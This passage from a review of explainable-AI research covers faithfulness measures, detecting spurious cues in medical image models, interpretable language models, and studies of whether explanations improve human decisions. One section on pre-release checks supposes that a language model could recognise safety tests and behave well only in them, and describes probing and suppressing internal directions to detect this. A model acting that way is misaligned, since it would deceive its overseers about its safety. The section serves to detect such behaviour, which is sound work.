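| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so it has the best possible infidelity. But its top two features produce a score of only 1 on their own, which gives it the worst sufficiency. Explanation B has the best sufficiency, because features 2 and 3 keep the score at 7. Explanation C has the best comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which produce a score of 1. The rankings conflict even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score, because features that have little effect separately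 can have a large effect together.

Changing the settings of a single criterion can also reverse how it ranks two explanations. In the toy credit model, attributions of 0.50 for the job and 0.30 for the clean record predict the effect of each single removal exactly, but they predict a drop of 0.80 when both features are removed, and the actual drop is 0.60. SHAP's attributions of 0.40 and 0.20 predict the joint removal exactly but miss each single removal by 0.10. SHAP therefore has the worse infidelity if the evaluator removes only one feature at a time (0.01 against 0), but the better infidelity if the evaluator weights all three possible removals equally (about 0.007 against 0.013).

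Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of representing a model accurately leaves open which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results, and that these choices have to be based on how the explanation will be used. They do not conclude that faithfulness is meaningless or that the criteria are faulty. They test their view on the reasons that US lenders must give refused applicants, and find that some choices can be justified in this setting while others remain open. A bank officer who wants to know whether the two reasons on the screen would have been enough for the score is asking about sufficiency. An auditor who wants to know how far the score would fall if the model could not see an applicant's postcode and employer is asking about comprehensiveness, and the same explanation may do well on the first measure and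 badly on the second.

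## What can developers and auditors learn from explanations?

Developers can check an explanation in ways that a loan officer can't, because they can change the inputs, the training data or the model and see what happens. An explanation that is only roughly faithful can still help them if they treat it as a hypothesis to test.

### Finding and removing a wrong cue

Suppose a developer trains a model to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. Most of the arthritic X-rays came from one hospital, which prints a small tag in the corner of its images, and the model has learned to use the tag to predict arthritis. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) begins with an example like this. The tag is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. *Reproducibility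 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a real pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays, because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

An explanation is supposed to help the developer in four steps:

1. A heatmap for an X-ray that the model labelled arthritic highlights the tag, so the developer suspects that the model relies on it.
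2. The developer pastes the tag onto X-rays of healthy knees and runs the model again. If many outputs switch to "arthritis", the suspicion was right.
3. The developer crops the tags out of the training images and retrains the model, or adjusts the model directly.
4. The developer pastes the tag onto healthy X-rays again, to check that it no longer changes the output.

Adebayo and colleagues turn the second step into a score. They start with images that lack the tag and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They then add the tag and calculate the share of images that switch to that class. In their experiments, they counted a model as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue they tried.

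This test protects the developer from one kind of unfaithful explanation. If the heatmap highlights the tag by mistake, pasting the tag won't change the model's output, and the developer loses only an hour. A heatmap that misses the tag does more harm because it gives the developer nothing to test.

Accuracy on held-out images may not expose the fault either, since those images usually contain the same cue. Delzer and Bender built sets of 1,000 images in which 98% of one class had a cue and 2% of the other did. A model that used only the cue would classify 98% of the validation images correctly, but only 50% of a set in which the cue was equally common in both classes. Four of the 200 validation images broke the pattern, too few to show whether a correction has worked.

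Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting image models, and those that used explanations generally did better than those that did not. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to devise. A generator alters each X-ray just enough to flip the model's output, and an expert looks at the result. If the knee now looks arthritic, the developer discards the image. If only the tag has changed, the image keeps its original label and joins the training set, so the model sees more healthy knees with tags. The method works even if every arthritic X-ray in the original data has a tag and no healthy one does. (In large experiments an unbiased model can replace the expert, but a developer who had such a model would not need the correction.)

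Finding every affected image by hand is slow. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, reduce the work by looking inside the network. One of their examples is a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where patients with the condition have pacemakers more often than healthy patients do. Starting from a few X-rays with pacemakers, they find a direction h in the network's internal activations that separates these from X-rays without pacemakers. Each further image x, with activations a(x), then gets the score

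s = h · a(x)

and an expert checks the highest-scoring images first. Each round of checking improves the labels, which in turn improve the direction. The procedure found X-rays with pacemakers that the dataset's own labels had missed.

The developer can then penalise the model for responding to this direction, or remove the direction from its activations. Pahde and colleagues warn of "collateral damage" to valid information that the network represents in a similar way. In a model that detects skin cancer, for example, the colours that indicate a dangerous lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone.

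### Cues that nobody suspects

By 2022, several research teams had used explanations to expose spurious cues, such as the snow behind wolves in photographs. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the people in these demonstrations had often known or suspected the cue beforehand, and asked whether explanations would help a developer who did not already suspect it.

Researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, so that the cue always appeared with one class. They then compared the explanations of models that relied on the cue with those of normal models. They measured the visual similarity of heatmaps on a scale where two random images score well below 0.1 and anything above 0.75 is high.

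On hand X-rays that contained the tag, heatmaps from the faulty models resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 across four attribution methods. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The tag also produced false alarms, because heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. The same weakness later appeared in the watermark experiments of 2026.

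A developer who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On such images, the faulty and normal models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown cue. On their scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. But a developer normally has no fault-free copy of the model for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

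They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. They saw a heatmap method (SmoothGrad), a concept method, a list of influential training images, or no explanation. The concept method, TCAV, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the developer names, such as "hospital tag". The median ratings were:

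| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the midpoint. This helped somewhat, but people were only hesitant about the model, and those who saw training images were just as hesitant about the normal one. Only people who had both a warning and the concept method rejected the faulty model.

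A reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a measure comparable across all types of explanation and argued that some types may detect unknown cues after all.

Developers can also search thousands of explanations for patterns, instead of having to notice a cue in a single heatmap. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), introduced in 2019, groups images with similar heatmaps. If the heatmaps for one group of X-rays all highlight the same corner, the developer can open those images and find the tag. Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to a skin-cancer model and found a group of images with the black circle left by a microscope. Rulers appeared in different places from image to image, so images with rulers formed a group only when the method compared the importance of the network's internal features instead of pixels. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026)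 did something similar for sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They collected recurring patterns in a model's explanations for people to inspect, and found models that relied on laughter to detect applause.

These results are more encouraging than those of 2022, but the cues were mostly ones the researchers had planted or already knew about. An unusual group of images can also reflect medically valid reasoning that the model seldom uses, so an expert has to judge each group. A very common cue may not look unusual. Pahde and colleagues detected every cue they considered, but no single method found them all. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled with complex cues and with cases where very few images broke the pattern.

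### How data scientists read the tools

A correct explanation doesn't help a developer who misreads it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in census data used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at age 38.

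They watched 11 data scientists explore the data with one of two tools. One was SHAP, applied to a model made of many decision trees. The other displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + …

Its user can look at the curve for age and read off what each age contributes.

Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike at 38, and only one noticed that three differently named job categories were the same. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One explained the spike by saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

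Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The false charts reduced people's confidence in the model, but not their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model ready for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in the explanation of a single prediction represented, and more than half did not understand them at all.

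Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The survey did not let participants explore the data, which may have made the problems harder to find. But the 11 people in the first study could explore freely and still missed most of the problems. Two years later, Krishna and colleagues' study of conflicting attributions found that data scientists had similar difficulty.

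### When an audit depends on the type of model

An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses applicants' sex may check whether it is among the features with the largest attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* shows how much the result can depend on the type of model. The study trained five types of model on each of 24 datasets. Four types were based on decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight. The study then compared how SHAP values ranked the features in cases where all five models made the same prediction.

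The average rank correlation was 0.68 between tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Of all pairs, 35% had a correlation below 0.5. Correlations with logistic regression were lower partly because logistic regression gives each feature a contribution that does not depend on the others, while trees can learn interactions. If income depends on education and experience in combination, a tree can represent this, but logistic regression can only approximate it, even with more data.

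Two models count as giving the same answer here if both say yes or both say no, even if one puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 51% and the other at 95%. Some of the disagreement between their explanations may come from such differences. Model type doesn't account for all of it either, since even pairs of neural networks had correlations below 0.5 in 34% of comparisons, against 47% to 49% for a network paired with another type of model. The gap between tree pairs and mixed pairs shrank from 0.26 with SHAP to 0.08 with LIME.

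For 200 people in the census data who got the same prediction from logistic regression and a tree-based model, logistic regression typically gave the largest attributions to education, sex and age. The tree-based model typically gave them to marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor who checked whether sex was among the top three features would flag the logistic regression but clear the tree-based model.

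Both sets of attributions may be faithful to their models, but the second list does not show that sex has no effect on the predictions. In this dataset, "relationship" includes the values "husband" and "wife", so a model can infer a person's sex from it. Even without this proxy, a low attribution for sex would not rule out an effect, given the impossibility results for attributions. The auditor needs to change the recorded sex and rerun the model, and to compare error rates and refusals for men and women. They also need to examine the model the bank uses, because attributions from a simpler stand-in may describe different reasons even if the two models agree on every applicant. A bank with two equally accurate models could also choose the one whose attributions look less discriminatory.

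*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* suggests checking how far several models' attributions agree on a particular case. When their average correlation was above 0.7, the explanation agreed with an additional model's 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. If the correlation is low, an auditor knows that another model would probably have produced a different explanation.

### Models that people can read directly

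In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop using post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and build inherently interpretable models instead. According to Kaur and colleagues, she objects that post hoc explanations may not represent the model faithfully. Suppose a short list of rules is meant to explain a bank's complex model. If the rules match the model for every applicant, the bank could use the rules and discard the model. If they don't, they misdescribe the model's decisions for some applicants, and the loan officer can't tell which. This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model. A SHAP value does not imitate the model and can be exactly correct, though people may still misread it.

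The usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, holds in some comparisons but not others. On Kaur and colleagues' census data, the generalized additive model, which developers can read as a set of curves, was right 90.7% of the time and the tree-based model 90.4%. Across the 24 datasets in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, logistic regression averaged 79.2% and the best tree-based model 82.7%, a difference of 35 decisions per thousand. All of these models used default settings, so careful tuning might change the gap. The difference in accuracy evidently depends on the data and on which readable model the developer chooses, and a bank can measure it before deciding.

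Even a readable model has to be read carefully. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who used the additive model understood their charts better, and with less effort, than people who used SHAP. They were also more suspicious of the model when the charts were false. But the participant who thought the spike at 38 made sense was looking at the additive model.

The objection that rule lists do not scale to images and text is harder to answer. A table of loan applications has perhaps 20 columns, each meaningful on its own. A single pixel of an X-ray or a single word of an essay means little by itself, so even a short list of rules about pixels would be unreadable.

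In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to build a readable language model. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They extracted more than 33,000 readable concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They then inserted a layer just before the model's output to represent these concepts.

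An ordinary language model turns its input into a list of numbers, h, and scores each possible word y by multiplying h by that word's weights W_y. Steerling-8B makes h a sum of concepts plus a remainder that no named concept covers. In simplified form, if concept k has strength c_k and direction e_k, and the remainder is r, then

score of y = Σ_k c_k (e_k · W_y) + r · W_y

A word with a score of 3.0 might get 2.1 of that from "contract law", 0.4 from "formal writing" and 0.5 from the remainder. These contributions add up exactly to the score, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

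Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability by the conditions that make an explanation faithful, and they train the model to meet those conditions. They argue that ordinary training does not tie an explanation's variables, its labels or the effects of changing it to the computation behind the output. In Steerling-8B, the concepts are part of that computation, labelled text gives them their names, and strengthening or weakening a concept changes what the model writes. The model also learns by filling in masked words, so masking a word removes its information without giving the model an unfamiliar input.

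Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the interpretable design and how much from less training. A better test compared models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer lowered performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale, while larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The layer accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would account for less than 1% in the largest models.

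This is good evidence against the claim that interpretability requires greater trade-offs as language models grow. But Steerling-8B is not readable the way a short rule list is. The sum shows that "contract law" raised a word's score by 2.1, but the network that decided how strongly "contract law" applied is still large and opaque. The remainder also has no readable name. An auditor can trace the last step of the computation exactly but has to investigate the earlier steps by other means.

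### Evidence from a model's internals before release

A laboratory can also examine the internals of an ordinary language model before deciding whether to release it. For example, it may want to know whether the model distinguishes safety tests from real use, since a model that does may behave well only in tests. The laboratory can train a probe, a small classifier, to distinguish tests from real conversations using only the model's internal activations.

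If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that separates the two. As Madsen and colleagues point out, this does not show that the model uses the information. To find out, the laboratory can suppress the direction the probe found and run the safety tests again. If harmful answers become more common, the earlier results were probably too favourable. The increase might also occur because the suppression damaged the model in other ways, so the laboratory should suppress unrelated directions of the same size for comparison.

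A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In Pahde and colleagues' X-ray models, directions from later layers could identify pacemakers, but directions from earlier layers could not. Someone who examined only an early layer might have concluded that the model did not represent pacemakers. A search for named concepts is also limited to those somebody thought to name, as it was for the hospital tag. Evidence from a model's internals can give a laboratory a good reason to delay a release, but a clean result can't establish that the model is safe.

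### From the model to the world

Scientists sometimes hope to use explanations to learn about both a model and the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify conclusions about the phenomenon.

Reliability compares the predictions of a model h with the outcomes of the phenomenon f that it predicts. Faithfulness compares an explanation g of the model with h itself. Neither comparison covers how f produces its outcomes, so neither can show that the model works in the same way as the phenomenon.

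If all the patients with enlarged hearts in a group had pacemakers and no other patients did, a model could identify enlarged hearts without error by looking only for pacemakers. An explanation that highlighted the pacemaker would be perfectly faithful to the model, but it would be wrong to conclude that pacemakers enlarge hearts. A more detailed explanation, such as a map of the network's internal circuits, would provide more information about the network but wouldn't add anything about hearts.

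Some philosophers reply that reliable tracking is enough to justify belief. Oh and Jin agree when the belief is a prediction. A doctor may be justified in believing a model's prediction that certain patients have enlarged hearts without knowing why the model is right. Oh and Jin think a claim about causes needs more support, and they allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis only if scientists connect it to existing theory, find matching evidence in systems they already understand, or test it on the phenomenon itself.

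Developers can still use explanations despite this argument, because "this model relies on the hospital tag" is a claim about the model that they can test by pasting in the tag. Whether the tag is a wrong cue depends on facts about arthritis, so developers need someone who understands the disease to judge that.

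## Do explanations improve people's decisions on average?

A loan officer, unlike a developer, usually has to decide using the explanation she is given. To test whether explanations help people like her, researchers show two groups the same AI outputs, one with explanations and one without, and compare the groups' decisions. The result depends partly on what the researchers measure.

### Scoring the same decisions in different ways

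Suppose an AI chooses between two answers and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user either accepts each output or picks the other answer, so rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer. In this invented example, explanations make her accept more of everything:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
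| Agreement with the AI | 78% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 81% |
| Underreliance (right outputs rejected) | 15% | 5% |
| Overreliance (wrong outputs accepted) | 50% | 75% |

Suppose explanations raise the accuracy of a person who makes decisions with an AI's advice from 78% to 81%. In 100 decisions, she gets eight right that she would otherwise have got wrong, and five wrong that she would otherwise have got right. But she now accepts three quarters of the AI's errors instead of half. If her employer relies on her mainly to catch those errors, it would be better off without the explanations.

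The effect of explanations on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If she accepted right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, but the AI was right in only 60 of 100 cases, explanations would lower her accuracy from 71% to 67%. They would raise her accuracy only if the AI was right more than five times in seven. Researchers can therefore make the same explanations look useful or harmful by choosing different cases.

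Agreement with the AI is even less informative, since it counts accepting wrong answers as well as right ones. A user who accepted every output from an 80% accurate AI would agree with it 100% of the time but be right only 80% of the time.

Trust ratings measure decisions even less directly. Sun asked participants how much they relied on a system and recorded how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Reported reliance was higher among people who used the explanations more and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more.

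Schemmer and colleagues proposed two separate measures in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out. The user answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Each is the share of those cases in which the final answer is right:

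relative AI reliance = errors corrected by following right advice / errors that right advice could have corrected

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / right answers that wrong advice could have spoiled

Suppose the user in the example would have been right on her own in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI was right and 15 of the 20 where it was wrong, and that she never changes an answer that matches the AI's. Right advice could then help her correct 20 errors. She corrects 8 of them without explanations and 16 with them, so relative AI reliance rises from 40% to 80%. Wrong advice could lead her to abandon 15 right answers. She keeps 10 of them without explanations and 5 with them, so relative self-reliance falls from 67% to 33%. In the other five cases where the AI was wrong, she had made the same mistake on her own. The overreliance rate includes these cases,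 although the AI didn't influence her answers.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off in explanations that include similar examples. People were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one (relative AI reliance) than when explanations showed only features. But their tendency to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance) was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation.

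A combined score can hide whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against treating its overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

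Studies also label the same behavior differently. Raees and Papangelis compare several schemes for classifying combinations of a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one counts as "appropriate reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another. Two papers can therefore report opposite effects on "overreliance" even if people behaved the same way in both.

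### An AI about as accurate as its users

By 2021, several experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. With such a gap, anything that makes people follow the AI more will raise their accuracy, and using the AI alone would raise accuracy further.

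Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as their participants. Each participant either judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for 50 book reviews, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. In pilot studies, people without help had scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on law.

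The researchers recruited 1,626 people and assigned those who passed a screening test to different conditions, with about 100 in each. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which is the estimated percentage chance that the answer is right. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words or phrases that either LIME or one of the researchers had selected. For the law questions, they were short written arguments. Some groups saw reasons only for the AI's answer, and others also saw reasons for its second choice.

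Help from the AI improved decisions, but adding explanations to its answer and confidence produced no significant further improvement on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people who saw the answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone. Those who also saw LIME's automatic highlights, which show the reasons for the answer, were right 88% of the time. Explanations that a person had written or selected did no better, so the quality of the automatic highlights was probably not the main reason explanations didn't help.

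Bansal and colleagues separated the cases by whether the AI was right and found a pattern like the one in the invented example. On beer reviews and law questions, seeing reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. According to the paper's summary, explanations increased acceptance of the AI's answer "regardless of its correctness".

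Book reviews were an exception, where seeing reasons for the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found it easy to judge the reviews the AI got wrong, saw it make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This was an interpretation after the fact, but it fits what participants reported, since those who judged book reviews were the most likely to say they had ignored the AI.

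They also tried adapting the explanation to the AI's confidence. Participants saw reasons only for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and reasons for the alternative as well when it was low. This made them less likely to agree with low-confidence answers, but not significantly more accurate overall. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can then work out the right one. And when the AI was confident but wrong, participants saw only reasons for the wrong answer.

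Participants were more likely to call the AI's assistance useful when they saw the adaptive explanations with human-selected phrases than when they saw only the AI's confidence. The shares were 70% and 57% for beer reviews, 65% and 49% for books, and 63% and 45% for law. A company that used a satisfaction survey to choose between these displays would have picked the explanations and gained no measurable accuracy.

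### Averages across experiments

A single study can miss a small benefit, so it helps to combine many. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used classification tasks, gave explanations during the task and assigned different people to different conditions. Haag compared AI with explanations to no AI (about 4,600 participants) and to the same kind of AI support without explanations (about 7,700).

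The results are standardised effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means that one group was five points more accurate. The third column below uses this assumption to translate Haag's results:

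| Comparison | Effect size | Gain in accuracy (points) | Significantly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 5.2 | Yes |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.9 | Yes |
| – studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 | No |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 1.1 | Yes |
| – studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 | Yes |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 1.1 | Yes |
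| – similar examples | 0.07 | 0.7 | No |
| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.2 | No |

Suppose we pick one person at random from each group and compare their scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the person with the AI and explanations would do better about 64% of the time. With an effect of 0.09, the person with explanations would beat the person with the AI alone about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if explanations made no difference.

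Most of the benefit in the first row therefore comes from the AI's outputs. A vendor that compared staff using its AI with explanations to unaided staff could truthfully report a sizeable improvement, even if the explanations contributed almost nothing.

Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result, such as missing details about how researchers assigned people to groups. Studies at higher risk reported larger benefits, and the differences between the three risk levels were statistically significant. Without the four studies at high risk, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. For the 17 studies at low risk, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. These studies are compatible with no benefit or a gain of up to 1.4 points on the scale above, but a large average benefit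 is unlikely.

Feature attributions are the only type of explanation in the table with a significant effect, but the differences between the three types were small enough to be due to chance. Haag therefore concludes that the type of explanation doesn't account for the variation in results. A bank would have little basis here for choosing attributions over similar examples.

The effect was small in most study conditions, rather than an average of many large successes and failures. Five unusual conditions accounted for most of the variation, and without them the average was 0.10 and the results were much more consistent. However, Haag measures accuracy, so people in these studies may have accepted both more right outputs and more wrong ones, as in the invented example. The analysis also excludes explanations that people see after a task to help them learn. And it uses AI support as the baseline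 whether or not that support includes a confidence score, which may already provide some of what an explanation is meant to add.

### Combinations of people and AI

An earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), used a stricter standard, comparing people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. It collected 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. On performance alone, it would usually have been better to let either the person or the AI decide.

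The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI by 0.54, but when people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People alone scored 55% on fake hotel reviews and the combination scored 69%, while on photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

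Explanations made little difference to how well people and AI performed together. Together they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. They did better than people alone, by 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how work is divided between people and AI. Their comparison is weaker than Haag's because the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks, participants and models. The experiments also differed in whether participants learned the right answers during the task, a difference that a later reanalysis examines.

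The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find experiments and extract their results, and had covered 420 papers by late October 2026. The overall pattern was similar. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

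That finding is more favourable to explanations than the one from 2024, but it doesn't show that explanations caused the gains. The baseline was people working without AI, so a larger gain could come from a better AI that happened to provide explanations. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Haag's 0.09 is still the more direct estimate of what explanations add, though it covers older kinds of explanation.

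### Explanations and reported trust

Explanations might still change how people feel about a system, even if they hardly change accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the scale they adopt.

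Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation is therefore little evidence of whether people relied on the systems more, and none of whether the systems were trustworthy.

Explanations can also lower trust. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who had to decide whether to block internet domains that might be malicious. Those who used a system with explanations trusted it less afterwards and performed no better. The study's qualitative results suggest that participants applied their own criteria and that seeing where the AI's boundaries lay could make them suspicious. Lower trust could have helped them catch errors, but their performance gives no sign that it did.

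### Clinicians and deliberately faulty advice

Crowdworkers who judge beer reviews have little at stake and no training. A doctor might benefit more from an explanation, because she knows which parts of a medical image matter and could recognise a bad reason.

In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Every clinician saw some cases with advice from a standard model and others with advice from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen group also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, even though the highlights could have revealed that the model was relying on something irrelevant. This is direct evidence against the idea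 that professionals will notice a faulty model if they can see what its advice is based on, at least with highlighted images and in a short exercise.

When the AI's advice is mostly good, explanations seem to add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of clinical studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from the heatmap, about one extra correct scan for every five surgeons, was not statistically significant. Some of it may have come from looking at the scans again, since the surgeons saw the three versions in sequence.

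The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, and several of these did not test decisions. One of the eight found that counterfactual explanations scored higher than two kinds of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but its 118 participants were not experts. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust. Such ratings may help a hospital predict whether staff will accept a tool, but they are poor evidence that it will improve diagnoses.

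Some clinical experiments could not have detected overreliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded clinicians to accept all of it would have produced perfect accuracy. The paper acknowledges this limit and recommends testing different kinds of AI error.

The most encouraging recent result comes from a sleep medicine study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025). Eight professionals marked arousals, which are brief disturbances in a patient's sleep, on overnight recordings. Each worked with two versions of the same AI. The "black box" version only suggested where arousals began, while the "white box" version also gave reasons. The suggestions were shown either from the start or only after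 the professional had finished, as a check.

When professionals used the white box version as a check, their accuracy in identifying individual arousals was about 30% higher than with black box help. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none, although the extra information took them longer to use.

It is hard to credit the explanations with this improvement, because the white box version showed more than which signals had influenced the AI. It also showed the AI's confidence at every moment, the threshold it used and the most likely starting point of each arousal. Any of these might have helped without the feature attributions.

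Each condition also used a different patient's recording. The AI had found 95% of the arousals in the recording for the white box check, compared with 82% and 85% in the two black box recordings. Professionals may have done better in the white box check partly because the AI had given them better suggestions.

The 30% figure measures agreement with the annotations that Kraft and colleagues had used to train the AI, so following the AI would tend to increase that agreement even if the annotations were wrong. This is a concern for arousals because the eight professionals and the original annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

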